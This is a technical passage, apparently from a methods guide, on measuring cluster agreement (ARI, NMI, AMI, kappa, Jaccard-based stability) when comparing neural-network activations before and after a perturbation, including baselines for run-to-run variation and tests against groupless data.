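CKA is 1 for the rotation and the shift, and re-clustering recovers all four groups in both cases. But if inputs are assigned to the old centroids after the shift, each is nearest to one of the two centroids with a positive value on unit 1, so the four groups become two.

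The rotation moves each group as a block to a different group's centroid. No input keeps its old centroid, but ARI is still 1 because it ignores cluster names. When the centroids are fixed, cluster 1 is the same place before and after the perturbation, and a score that ignores names loses this information. The share of inputs that keep their centroid is then more useful. Cohen's kappa corrects this share for chance by subtracting the expected share and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, treat kappa and ARI as two results of the same adjustment. Kappa is −0.33 for the rotation and 0.33 for the shift.

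Choosing between re-clustering and reusing the old centroids is like choosing between refitting a probe and reusing an old one. The old centroids are appropriate if another system will keep using them, such as a monitor that looks up the nearest centroid for each new input. Reusing them also avoids the random variation of a second clustering run. Re-clustering is appropriate for testing whether the same inputs still group together, even if the clusters have moved.

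Fränti recommends the centroid index, which combines the two approaches. It takes two separate clusterings, matches each centroid to the nearest one in the other clustering, and counts the centroids left without a match. It would be 2 after the shift and 0 after the rotation, so it would not detect the exchange of positions either. It also requires X and Y to have the same units, whereas ARI and NMI with re-clustering can compare layers of different widths.

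### The adjusted Rand index

ARI counts pairs of inputs. Let M be the number of all pairs, S_X the number that share a cluster in the old partition, S_Y the number that share one in the new partition, and T the number that share one in both. A cluster of size s contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. For change A:

- M = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950
- S_X = 4 × 300 = 1,200
- S_Y = 2 × 1,225 = 2,450
- T = 4 × 300 = 1,200, because every pair that was together has stayed together

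The plain Rand index is the share of input pairs on which the two partitions agree, meaning that both put the pair in the same cluster or both separate it. Here it is 3,700/4,950, or 0.75. The index is hard to interpret because most pairs are apart in any partition with many clusters. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) derives an approximation by which two random partitions into ten clusters agree on about 82 per cent of pairs.

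ARI corrects for this by asking how large T would be by chance. The usual chance model keeps all cluster sizes fixed and shuffles the inputs among the clusters. It is called the permutation model, or the model with fixed margins, because the row and column totals of the contingency table stay the same. After a shuffle, any two inputs are equally likely to occupy any of the M pairs of places, and S_Y of those pairs lie within one cluster. Each of the S_X pairs that were together therefore has a probability of S_Y/M of being together again:

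expected T = S_X × S_Y / M = 1,200 × 2,450 / 4,950 = 593.9

The last step rescales the difference so that identical partitions score 1:

ARI = (T − expected T) / (½(S_X + S_Y) − expected T)

For change A this is (1,200 − 593.9) / (1,825 − 593.9) = 0.49.

Shuffled inputs give an ARI of 0 on average. ARI is negative when fewer pairs stay together than chance predicts. For example, if the old partition groups inputs a with b and c with d, and the new one groups a with c and b with d, no pair stays together and ARI is −0.5. If the perturbation collapses everything into one cluster, T and its expected value both equal S_X, so ARI is 0.

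ARI falls to 0.49 after change A even though no pair that was together has separated. This happens because the denominator uses the average of S_X and S_Y as the ceiling for T. T can never exceed either one, so it reaches their average only if they are equal. Lippitt and colleagues discuss a variant, hierarchical ARI, that uses the smaller of the two as the ceiling and is 1 whenever one partition determines the other. It is 1 after change A because each input's old cluster determines its new one. A researcher who finds a low ARI and a hierarchical ARI near 1 can conclude that clusters have merged or split cleanly, without scattering the inputs.

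### Normalised and adjusted mutual information

NMI is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the cluster of a randomly chosen input is. With pᵢ as the share of inputs in cluster i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four equal clusters have an entropy of 2 bits, and two equal clusters have an entropy of 1 bit.

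Mutual information is the amount by which knowing an input's cluster in one partition reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other. With pᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ/n as the share of inputs in a cell and qⱼ as the share in new cluster j, it is

I = Σ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ qⱼ))

where empty cells contribute nothing. After change A, each of the four occupied cells holds a quarter of the inputs, twice the eighth expected if the partitions were unrelated. The logarithm of 2 is 1, so the four cells contribute 0.25 bits each and the mutual information is 1 bit. Before anyone looks at the new partition, an input's old cluster is one of four. The new cluster narrows it down to two.

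NMI divides this amount by a quantity that depends on the two entropies. Gates and Ahn list six upper bounds that researchers have proposed, and the four that use only the entropies give different scores for the same table:

| Divisor | Value in bits | NMI after change A |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Larger entropy | 2 | 0.50 |

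An NMI value is therefore incomplete unless its divisor is named. *Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography for Visual Interpretation* (2025) states that it uses the arithmetic mean, as the scikit-learn library does. In the rest of this section, NMI means the arithmetic-mean version.

Mutual information cannot be negative, so chance overlaps raise its average above zero, just as they raise standard CKA. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) removes the average:

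AMI = (I − expected I) / (½(H_X + H_Y) − expected I)

Here H_X and H_Y are the entropies of the old and new partitions. The expected value comes from the same fixed-margins model as in ARI. Its exact calculation averages over every count that each cell could hold, weighted by the count's probability under shuffling. An approximation is often good enough. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, shows that when two partitions are nearly independent, mutual information is about half of Pearson's chi-square statistic, computed from shares instead of counts. For r old clusters, c new clusters and n inputs, this gives

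expected I ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2(n − 1))

in natural units, which become bits when divided by 0.693. For change A it is about 0.02 bits, so AMI is 0.66 and the correction hardly matters.

### Cluster agreement in the worked example

The scores for both changes show how much depends on the number of clusters.

| Change and clustering | ARI | NMI | AMI | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, four clusters before and two after | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
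| A, four clusters before and after | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.994 |
| B, four clusters before and after | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| A, two clusters before and after | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.994 |
| B, two clusters before and after | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the researcher keeps k at 4 although only two groups are left. Real activations rarely coincide exactly, so k-means would split each group of 50 along whatever small variation remained. If that variation is unrelated to the lost unit, the split mixes the old clusters. A typical table then has 12 or 13 inputs in each of eight cells, and 576 pairs of inputs share a cluster both before and after the perturbation, compared with 290.9 expected by chance. The extra split lowers ARI from 0.49 to 0.31, although the perturbation did no further damage.

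With four clusters, both indices detect the loss of the weaker unit (change A), which CKA almost misses, and are unaffected by the harmless exchange of scales (change B), which CKA exaggerates. With two clusters, they rank the two changes as CKA does. K-means minimises squared distances, so with k = 2 it splits the inputs along the unit with more variance, which is unit 1 before the changes and after change A, but unit 2 after change B. Cluster agreement can therefore miss a loss in a low-variance direction for much the same reason as CKA, unless there are enough clusters to separate the inputs along that direction.

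Outliers and noise also affect k-means. Suppose one input moves by 100 along a silent unit, which lowers CKA to 0.10. With k = 4, k-means puts the outlier in its own cluster and merges two of the original groups, so ARI falls to 0.70 even though the other 99 inputs have not moved. If noise with a spread of 10 appears on a silent unit, k-means divides the inputs along that unit and ARI is close to 0, although the original groups remain intact on the other two units.

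### NMI rewards many clusters

Suppose a clustering of Y puts each of the 100 inputs in its own cluster. It groups no inputs together, and its ARI against the four original groups is 0. Mutual information, however, is 2 bits, the highest possible, because each singleton lies entirely inside one original group. The singletons have an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so dividing by the mean of the two entropies gives an NMI of 2/4.32, or 0.46. AMI is 0, because any shuffle of the singletons gives the same 2 bits.

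Less extreme cases have the same problem. Two random partitions of 100 inputs into ten groups of ten have an average NMI of 0.22. Using more inputs helps only if the number of clusters does not grow with them. With 10,000 inputs and 100 groups of 100 in each partition, the average is still about 0.12. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) notes that the important quantity for chance-level behaviour in general is the number of inputs per cell of the contingency table.

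Lim (2024), in *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection*, tested this with 1,024 objects in 32 equal groups. When Lim assigned the objects at random to more and more clusters, NMI rose, while ARI and AMI stayed near 0. Lim also split the original groups at random into ever smaller pieces, and NMI stayed high far beyond 32 clusters. With 1,024 singletons, the formula gives 0.67, the same NMI as the clean merger after change A. A perturbation that splits every group into single objects could therefore have the same NMI as one that merges the groups in pairs.

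A more ordinary clustering can also score high despite errors. On one benchmark dataset that Fränti reviews, an algorithm put 18 of 100 clusters in the wrong place and still reached an NMI of 0.96.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, attribute the problem to two biases. They describe mutual information as how much shorter a message transmitting the reference partition can be when the receiver already knows the other partition. The receiver also needs the contingency table to use that knowledge, but standard mutual information leaves out the length of the table. When the other partition puts each input in its own cluster, the table shows which reference group each input belongs to, so it contains the whole message. Their reduced mutual information includes the table's length, and these singleton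 clusters then score 0.

The other bias comes from dividing by an average that includes the entropy of the partition under test. Two candidates can then swap ranks solely because their entropies differ. This sometimes helps, as when plain mutual information ranks the 100 singletons (2 bits) above the two clean groups after change A (1 bit) and NMI reverses the order. Jerdee and colleagues regard such cases as luck and recommend dividing by the entropy of the reference partition only.

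In a before-and-after test, the partition of X is the natural reference. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of that partition gives the share of the old grouping that can be recovered from the new clusters, which is 0.5 after change A. Dividing it by the entropy of the new partition gives the share of the new grouping that can be recovered from the old clusters, which is 1. Unequal values like these indicate a merger, while two low values indicate that inputs have scattered across clusters. With k kept at 4, both values are about 0.5, so the artificial cuts look like scattering.

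Jerdee and colleagues then scored community-detection algorithms on artificial networks whose true groups are known. On many of these networks, NMI scored one algorithm highest in a setting that found far too many groups. Their own measure scored the same algorithm higher in its standard setting. They also criticise AMI because shuffled partitions produce nearly uniform contingency tables, unlike two partitions that resemble each other. But AMI and their measure led to fairly similar conclusions in these tests, so AMI is a reasonable substitute for someone without their software.

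The bias matters most when the number of clusters can vary. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, a reference partition divided 100 objects into four groups, and random partitions divided them into between 2 and 10 groups. The random partitions were all equally uninformative, but choosing the one with the highest NMI clearly favoured ten groups. AMI and especially ARI reduced this preference. A researcher who tries several values of k for Y and keeps the one with the highest NMI against X would repeat this mistake.

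### What counts as chance

The chance corrections in ARI and AMI use a fixed-margins model, which holds the number and sizes of clusters constant, so they are only as appropriate as that model. K-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. When Gates and Ahn ran it 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with k = 10, almost every run produced a different set of cluster sizes. They argue that the baseline should vary whatever the algorithm can vary, and they derive versions of ARI and AMI for two other models. One draws at random from all partitions with a given number of clusters, and the other from all partitions with any number of clusters.

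They also distinguish comparisons in which both partitions are random from one-sided comparisons, in which a reference partition stays fixed. On the digits, the usual ARI against the true labels was consistently higher than the one-sided version with a fixed number of clusters, and most of the 400 runs ranked differently under the two versions. With hierarchical clustering of data from 35 studies of gene activity in tumours, seven results were better than chance by the usual ARI but worse than chance by the one-sided version, and the reverse was true for three.

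Suppose the partitions before and after a perturbation each divide 100 inputs into clusters of 90 and 10, and the two small clusters share only one input, the number expected by chance. The usual ARI is about 0. The one-sided version with a fixed number of clusters is 0.40, because most random partitions into two clusters are nearly even, and two very uneven partitions agree on many more pairs than an uneven one and a nearly even one do. Unlike the usual ARI, this version gives credit for similar cluster sizes.

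The usual ARI seems the better default for testing whether the same inputs still belong together, since similar cluster sizes alone are no evidence that they do. Its chance model is also the same as shuffling the rows of Y, the control already described for CKA. But it can hide a change in cluster sizes, so the sizes are worth reporting next to the score.

Replacing the chance model can cause other problems. Lippitt and colleagues prove that an adjusted index averages 0 under its chance model if the index's expected value and chosen maximum are the same for every table the model can produce. The permutation model meets this condition for ARI because shuffling preserves the row and column totals. A model that estimates cluster proportions from the data and draws new labels does not preserve those totals. Lippitt and colleagues construct an example in which adjusting with such a model produces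 an index that can never be positive. Anyone who designs a baseline for an unusual clustering method should therefore check by simulation that unrelated partitions average 0.

### Large clusters, small clusters

Because ARI counts pairs, large clusters dominate it. A cluster of 90 inputs contains 4,005 pairs, while a cluster of 10 contains 45. In another of Lim's tests, half of 1,024 objects were in one cluster, a quarter in another, and the rest in five small ones. Lim left the largest cluster alone and shuffled the other objects, and ARI differed markedly from the other indices. If the shuffle includes every object outside the largest cluster and preserves the cluster sizes, ARI is about 0.76 and NMI about 0.49. The largest cluster holds half of the objects but 77 per cent of the pairs that share a cluster.

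Mutual information gives more weight to small clusters. Gates explains this through the difference δᵢⱼ between a cell's actual share of the inputs and the share expected if the partitions were independent. Near independence, mutual information is about

½ Σ δᵢⱼ² / (pᵢ qⱼ)

Dividing by pᵢqⱼ magnifies departures from chance in cells where few inputs are expected. ARI uses pair counts without this division, so a small cluster that survives intact adds little to it.

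ARI and AMI turn out to be two cases of one formula. Romano and colleagues replace Shannon's entropy with a more general entropy that has an adjustable exponent q, and obtain

(Σ nᵢⱼ^q − E) / (½(Σ aᵢ^q + Σ bⱼ^q) − E)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the old and new cluster sizes and E is the expected value of the first sum under shuffling. With q = 2 the formula is ARI, and as q approaches 1 it becomes AMI. A larger exponent gives large cells more influence.

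Their comparison of two candidate partitions shows the practical effect. The reference and both candidates each have three clusters of 50. The cells below show how each candidate's clusters are distributed over the reference clusters.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 50, 0, 0 | 48, 1, 1 |
| Cluster 2 | 0, 44, 6 | 1, 46, 3 |
| Cluster 3 | 0, 6, 44 | 1, 3, 46 |
| Misplaced inputs | 12 | 10 |
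| ARI | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| AMI | 0.77 | 0.74 |

ARI is higher for the candidate with fewer misplaced inputs, and AMI is higher for the one with a perfectly pure cluster. Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the reference has large clusters of equal size, and AMI when it is unbalanced and contains small clusters. In a test of persistence, the relevant cluster sizes are those in the partition of X. If the property of interest is confined to a small group of inputs, such as the few texts on one topic, AMI is more likely to reflect a change in that group.

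### Which properties each index has

*Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova, 2021) defines properties that a good index should have and proves which indices have them.

| Property | ARI | NMI (arithmetic mean) | NMI (larger entropy) | AMI | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum only for identical partitions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
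| Same score in both directions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Improves whenever agreement improves | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Constant average for random partitions | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Convertible to a distance by a linear formula | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Computing time proportional to the number of inputs | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The third row requires the score to rise when some pairs start to agree and none stop agreeing. Gösgens and colleagues consider a violation fatal, so they advise against NMI normalized by the larger entropy. They would accept NMI normalized by the arithmetic mean only if all cluster sizes were known in advance, which they have not seen in practice. AMI takes longer to compute, but this is rarely an obstacle for a single comparison, since Romano and colleagues show that the time grows with the number of inputs times the larger of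 the two cluster counts.

The last column shows the correlation coefficient, one of the indices Gösgens and colleagues prefer. They rate it above ARI, which can rise when the only change is that more pairs share a cluster in one partition but not in the other. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists, one for each partition, that contain a 1 for every pair of inputs in the same cluster and a 0 for every other pair. After change A it is 0.57.

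This index is also closely related to CKA. If each cluster becomes a column with 1 for its members and 0 for all other points, the Gram matrix of those columns shows which pairs share a cluster. When the clusters within each partition are the same size, the correlation coefficient exactly equals the debiased CKA of the two sets of columns.

Gösgens and colleagues also measured how often the choice of index matters. They ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and used each index to rank pairs of algorithms by how close they came to the true groups. The rankings by ARI and NMI were opposite in 15.7 per cent of cases, and those by ARI and the correlation coefficient in 8.3 per cent.

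A further test compared two algorithms for grouping articles on a news site with a partition made by hand. ARI and the correlation coefficient were higher for one algorithm, AMI was higher for the other, and NMI was almost equal for both. A trial with users favoured the algorithm with the higher ARI. This is a single application, in which readers mostly see the largest clusters, so it doesn't show that ARI is better in general.

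The scores from the news site also show that values are not comparable across indices. For the same partition, the Rand index was 0.99, NMI 0.95, AMI 0.78 and ARI 0.60. A claim that clusters "agree at 0.95" means little without the name of the index. The contingency table is often small enough to print alongside the score.

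## How much clusterings vary when nothing has been perturbed

K-means and similar algorithms can divide the same activations differently each time they run, so a low ARI after a perturbation does not show that the perturbation changed the clusters. The repeat level is the score from repeating the whole procedure without the perturbation. If two clusterings of the unperturbed activations have an ARI of only 0.6, an ARI of 0.6 between clusterings from before and after the perturbation is no evidence of a change.

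### Two partitions of the same activations

The worked example with 100 inputs shows how much the starting positions can matter. Suppose k-means with two clusters starts from two randomly chosen inputs, at (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each input joins the nearer centroid, so the inputs split by unit 2. The centroids then move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), no input changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. Starting from (3, 1) and (−3, 1) splits the inputs by unit 1. The ARI between the two results is −0.01, although the activations are identical.

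The split by unit 2 is a local optimum. K-means can't improve it step by step, even though the other split has a lower sum of squared distances (100 rather than 900). Running k-means from many starts and keeping the result with the lowest sum usually avoids this problem.

Restarts don't help when several partitions are equally good. Suppose the 100 inputs lie evenly spaced on a circle and k is 4. Every division into four equal arcs has the same sum of squared distances, so the starting positions determine where the cuts fall. If all these divisions are equally likely, two runs have an average ARI of 0.54. The ARI is lowest, at 0.31, when the cuts of one run fall midway between those of the other.

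Fixing the random seed hides this instability but doesn't remove it. Clustering X twice with the same seed gives an ARI of exactly 1, but a tiny change in the activations can still lead the algorithm to a different partition. The repeat runs therefore need different seeds.

### Repeat levels in published work

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained an encoder that summarises the hidden states of the language model GPT-OSS-20B at each token as 128 numbers. They collected the states while the model solved mathematics problems, divided the summaries into 64 clusters with k-means and merged these into 12 groups. They interpret the groups as phases of reasoning, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. Anyone comparing such groups before and after perturbing the language model first needs to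 know how much the groups vary between k-means runs on the same summaries.

In *scCCVGBen for benchmarking of single-cell representation learning*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) clustered each fixed embedding of single-cell data five times with Leiden, an algorithm that looks for densely connected groups in a network of neighbouring cells. Across 45 combinations of dataset and embedding method, the median ARI between runs was 0.811, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.747 and 0.865.

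Agreement between repeat runs was much lower in a preprint on psychiatric records, *Deep learning-based stratification of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder from real-world data*. Cobuccio, Pielies Avellí and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them, to reduce 131 features per person to 40 numbers. They then ran k-means 100 times with identical settings. The median ARI between runs was 0.46 for 22,092 people, half of them patients, and 0.56 for an autoencoder trained on the 11,046 patients alone. R's k-means function uses a single start by default, so poor local optima may explain part of this variation.

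These scores are easier to judge against a simple model in which a random fraction f of the inputs in a partition is shuffled among the clusters. A pair of inputs then agrees beyond chance only if neither was shuffled, so the ARI with the original partition is about (1 − f)². An ARI of 0.811 corresponds to shuffling 10 per cent of the inputs, 0.56 to 25 per cent and 0.46 to 32 per cent. Real runs also differ by merging or splitting whole clusters, so these percentages only indicate the scale of the disagreement.

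### Measuring each source alone

*ChemoMAE* (2026), a study of spectral images of historical wood, points out that the meaning of a stability score depends on which steps the researcher repeats. The study repeated both training and clustering for its neural networks, but only clustering for its simpler baselines, whose representations were fixed. A lower ARI for the networks therefore can't show whether the training or the clustering was less stable.

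Four sources of variation need separate runs:

| Source | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Clustering, with a new seed each time | Activations, inputs, k |
| Choice of inputs | Clustering, on random subsets of the inputs | Network, k |
| Choice of k | Clustering, with neighbouring values of k | Activations, inputs |
| Training of the encoder | Training from a new seed, then clustering | Inputs, k, clustering settings |

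The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the number of restarts within each clustering run, and use the same number everywhere.
2. Cluster X with, say, 20 different seeds and compute the ARI for all 190 pairs of runs. Report the median and the spread.
3. Do the same for Y, because a perturbation can make the activations harder to cluster consistently.
4. Draw random subsets of 80 per cent of the inputs, cluster each one and compare pairs of partitions on the inputs they share. If the rows are tokens, draw whole texts.
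5. Repeat the clustering with k one or two lower and higher.
6. If the perturbation involves retraining, train several unperturbed networks from different seeds and cluster each one.
7. Repeat everything that varies between X and Y at the same time. This gives the repeat level for the actual comparison.

The last step is necessary because the separate effects aren't additive. The variation measured by resampling also includes variation from random starts, unless there are enough restarts to make that negligible. For a perturbation such as pruning, the comparison uses one trained network and one set of inputs, so random starts are the only source of baseline variation. Resampling then shows whether the result would hold for other inputs of the same kind.

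Suleimenov, Assemov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel*, measured several sources of variation separately on 21,832 sets of blood-test results. Their pipeline of scaling, principal components and k-means is also used on activations. With four clusters and 20 restarts per run, eight new seeds gave a mean ARI of 0.988 with the original partition. Two models fitted on random halves of the data had an ARI of 0.950 with each other. Changing k from 4 to 5 lowered the ARI to 0.767. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since splitting one of four equal clusters in half already lowers the ARI to about 0.91. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation instead of its interquartile range lowered the ARI to 0.786, a far larger drop than new seeds caused.

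Agreement often falls as the number of clusters grows. *AICCA* (2022), an atlas of cloud types, compares 30 clusterings fitted on different subsets of the data. The mean ARI across the 435 pairs drops from 0.48 with eight clusters to 0.32 with 48. But *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) found no such decline for embeddings of short texts. AMI hardly varied with the number of clusters beyond ten, whether the new clusterings used new seeds, 80 per cent of the texts or 80 per cent of the embedding's dimensions. The paper compared 100 clusterings of each kind with an original.

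Retraining the encoder can add variation that repeated clustering misses. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva et al., 2025) trained networks to predict how neurons respond to images and films, then clustered the neurons by the weights specific to each one. In the marmoset retina, where biologists have established distinct cell types, models trained from three seeds gave an ARI of 0.96. This figure comes from the paper's own method, which adds a training term that pulls neurons into clusters, so it doesn't show how stable ordinary embeddings are.

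An appendix to *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, a study of mouse visual cortex, separates the variation caused by retraining the model from the variation caused by the clustering's random start. With one trained model and three seeds for a Gaussian mixture (a clustering method that allows clusters of different spreads), agreement between the clusterings fell sharply as the number of clusters increased. With three trained models and the same mixture seed, agreement at more than 25 clusters was lower still. Repeating only the clustering would therefore have overstated how reproducible the groups were.

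Fu and colleagues also tried to measure variation between training seeds, but only one of their three datasets had more than one seed. The other two each contributed a spread of zero to the average, so the average is weak evidence about the encoder's stability.

Sometimes the claim concerns a summary of the clusters, such as the share of a model's outputs that falls in one of them. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) repeats such an analysis with 50 random starts. K-means divided 1,625 examples from Qwen3 language models into four clusters, and the paper assigned 251 examples from another model to them. The largest cluster for that model was the same as in the original analysis in 42 of the 50 runs. Its share ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, always below the original 83 per cent. The published 95 per cent interval of 77 to 87 per cent was computed by resampling only the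 251 examples, so it leaves out the variation from clustering. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, include this variation by clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 five times for each k and reporting the median of their final result.

### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering combines many runs into one partition. For every pair of inputs, the researcher records the share of runs that put both in the same cluster. These shares form the consensus matrix, and clustering its rows gives the final partition. Cobuccio and colleagues did this with their 100 runs of k-means.

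The four positions in the worked example show what the matrix adds. With k = 3, k-means has to leave two positions merged, and two solutions are equally good. One merges the positions on the right, (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the other merges those on the left. If each solution appears in half of the runs, the consensus matrix has these entries:

| Pair of inputs | Share of runs in the same cluster |
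|---|---|
| Same position | 1 |
| Different positions on the same side | 0.5 |
| Opposite sides | 0 |

Inputs at the same position are always clustered together, so the matrix shows all four groups even though each run found only three. An ARI of 0.46 between the two solutions would show that the runs disagree, and the matrix's values of 0.5 also show where they disagree.

The consensus partition needs its own baseline for agreement between repeats. The medians of 0.46 and 0.56 describe single runs, and the final clusters of Cobuccio and colleagues may be much more reproducible. To find out, a researcher would have to compare consensus partitions from two separate sets of 100 runs. In a before-and-after test, X and Y would each need a consensus partition from the same number of runs. The consensus matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs, and for 11,046 people it already has 122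 million entries.

*ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) repeatedly clusters a random part of the data and assigns each left-out input to one of the resulting clusters. After matching the clusters to a reference clustering, it counts how often each input falls in each cluster. These counts can show which inputs lack a settled cluster. An input assigned to the same cluster 98 times out of 100 has a clear place, while one split 52 to 48 between two clusters lies on a boundary. If a perturbation moves only boundary inputs, rerunning the algorithm on unperturbed data might have produced much the same change.

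### Finding the cluster that was lost

Hennig's bootstrap gives each cluster a separate stability score. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs two clusters share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Masoero, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis*, review the method, which works as follows:

1. Cluster the full data to get reference clusters U₁ to U_k.
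2. Draw a random sample of the inputs with replacement and cluster it.
3. For each reference cluster, find the new cluster with the highest Jaccard index and record that value. Count only reference members that are in the sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times, and average the values for each reference cluster.

For B samples, with Vᵢ as the clusters found in sample b, the score of cluster Uⱼ is

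(1/B) Σ_b maxᵢ |Uⱼ ∩ Vᵢ| / |Uⱼ ∪ Vᵢ|

If one clustering of the 100 inputs finds all four groups and another merges the two on the left, the ARI is 0.71. The Jaccard index is 1 for each group on the right and 0.5 (25/50) for each on the left, so it shows which clusters were affected.

A mean Jaccard index can hide occasional failures to recover a cluster, so the share of failures is worth reporting next to it. When Suleimenov and colleagues used five clusters, the weakest cluster had a mean index of 0.844, but its index was below 0.5 in 11 per cent of the samples. This rose to 23 per cent when they also refitted the scaling and principal components each time. With four clusters, the index never fell below 0.5 for any cluster, and refitting made almost no difference.

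The same calculation works for a perturbation, using the clusters of Y instead of those from a resample. If an original cluster has no good match in Y, its Jaccard scores without the perturbation show whether its disappearance is unusual. A cluster that disappears in a quarter of the unperturbed repeats could easily be missing from Y by chance.

Sampling with replacement duplicates some inputs, as it does in the bootstrap for CKA, and the copies can form artificially tight clumps. Sorooshyari and colleagues prefer subsets drawn without replacement, partly because the inputs left out can be used for testing. Hennig's score can be computed the same way for these subsets.

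### Stable clusters without real groups

In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and colleagues objected to using stability as evidence that clusters are real. They argued that, with enough data, stability depends on whether the quantity the algorithm minimises has a single best solution. If it does, resampled data give nearly the same partition, whether or not the inputs form groups. If several solutions tie for best, small changes in the sample determine which one the algorithm finds, so the partition is unstable.

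K-means is unstable on the circle of inputs because many solutions are equally good. If the 100 inputs lie evenly spaced along a straight line, k-means with two clusters cuts the line at or next to its middle from almost any starting point. Repeated runs agree almost perfectly, although the line has no more groups than the circle. Activations that vary mostly along one direction resemble the line, so k-means is likely to be highly stable on them even if they form a continuous cloud.

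A wrong number of clusters can also be stable. In the worked example there are four groups, and k-means with enough restarts gives these results:

| k | Best solutions | Average ARI between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One (split by unit 1) | 1 |
| 3 | Two, equally good | 0.73 |
| 4 | One (all four groups) | 1 |

A researcher choosing k by stability could not distinguish k = 2 from k = 4. With real groups of unequal size or spacing, k = 3 could also become stable, because one merger would then be better than the other.

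This also happens to published selection methods. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) tests several of them with k-means on artificial data with a known number of groups. On a dataset with nine groups, two established stability-based methods, by Lange and colleagues and by Ben-Hur and colleagues, both chose three. On another with 31 groups, they chose six and seven.

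Suleimenov and colleagues found reproducible clusters in blood-test data without separate groups. A test for multiple peaks found only one peak in each of the three principal components they clustered. Eight criteria for choosing k gave values from 1 to 5, and the gap statistic, which compares the clustering with uniformly scattered data, selected a single cluster. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, labelled at least 69 per cent of the records as noise. Yet the four k-means clusters were highly reproducible, with Jaccard scores between 0.965 and 0.981. Suleimenov and colleagues conclude that the data form a continuum and that the number of categories is a design choice.

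The four clusters also reappeared in a new set of 11,382 records. Clustering the new records from scratch agreed with assigning them to the old centroids at an ARI of 0.815, but with five clusters the ARI was only 0.328. So even when data lie on a continuum, some partitions are much more reproducible than others.

In a study of the mouse visual cortex, Nellen and colleagues' method roughly doubled the ARI between trained models, but the score had no clear peak between 5 and 60 clusters. They expected a peak at the true number of clusters, if there was one, and read its absence as a sign that the neurons form a continuum. Ben-David, von Luxburg and colleagues argue that stability need not peak at the true number, so the missing peak is only weak evidence. However, Nellen and colleagues also cite independent studies of neurons' shape and electrical properties that found no clear boundaries.

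### Testing against data without groups

A comparison with simulated data can show whether the activations contain more structure than a single cloud. Masoero and colleagues describe a test by McShane and colleagues that needs no clustering:

1. Simulate many datasets from a distribution without groups, such as a Gaussian.
2. For every input in the real and simulated datasets, compute the distance to its nearest neighbour.
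3. For each dataset, measure how far its distribution of these distances lies from the average of the other datasets.
4. Reject the hypothesis of no groups if the real data lie further away than 95 per cent of the simulated datasets.

Other statistics can replace the nearest-neighbour distances, including the stability of the clustering itself. A researcher can simulate Gaussian data with the same means and covariances as X, so that the simulated cloud is stretched in the same directions, and repeat the clustering on it in the same way. If the simulated data give an ARI of 0.95 between runs and X gives 0.96, the shape of the cloud is enough to explain the stability. Rejecting the Gaussian null is harder to interpret, because skewed or heavy-tailed activations can differ from a Gaussian without forming groups.

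An unsuitable reference makes the test too easy to pass. *A Two-Channel F-Transform Representation for Early Trajectory Characterization in Iterated Correlation Dynamics* (2026) clusters descriptions of numerical trajectories and compares the result with clusters in a copy of the data where each feature has been shuffled separately. The real data had better separated clusters than the shuffled data, and clustering runs from different starts agreed at an ARI of 0.988 with two clusters and 0.970 with three. The paper still cautions that the clusters are not a unique set of distinct types. This caution is justified because the shuffling removes correlations between features as well as any groups, so a single elongated cloud of points would also have better separated clusters than the shuffled data.

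Clusters can pass a test of this kind without being repeatable. Cobuccio and colleagues compared their consensus clusters with a simulated reference. Of the three values of k that other criteria had suggested, only k = 10 gave a significant result, yet single runs on the same patients agreed at a median ARI of 0.56.

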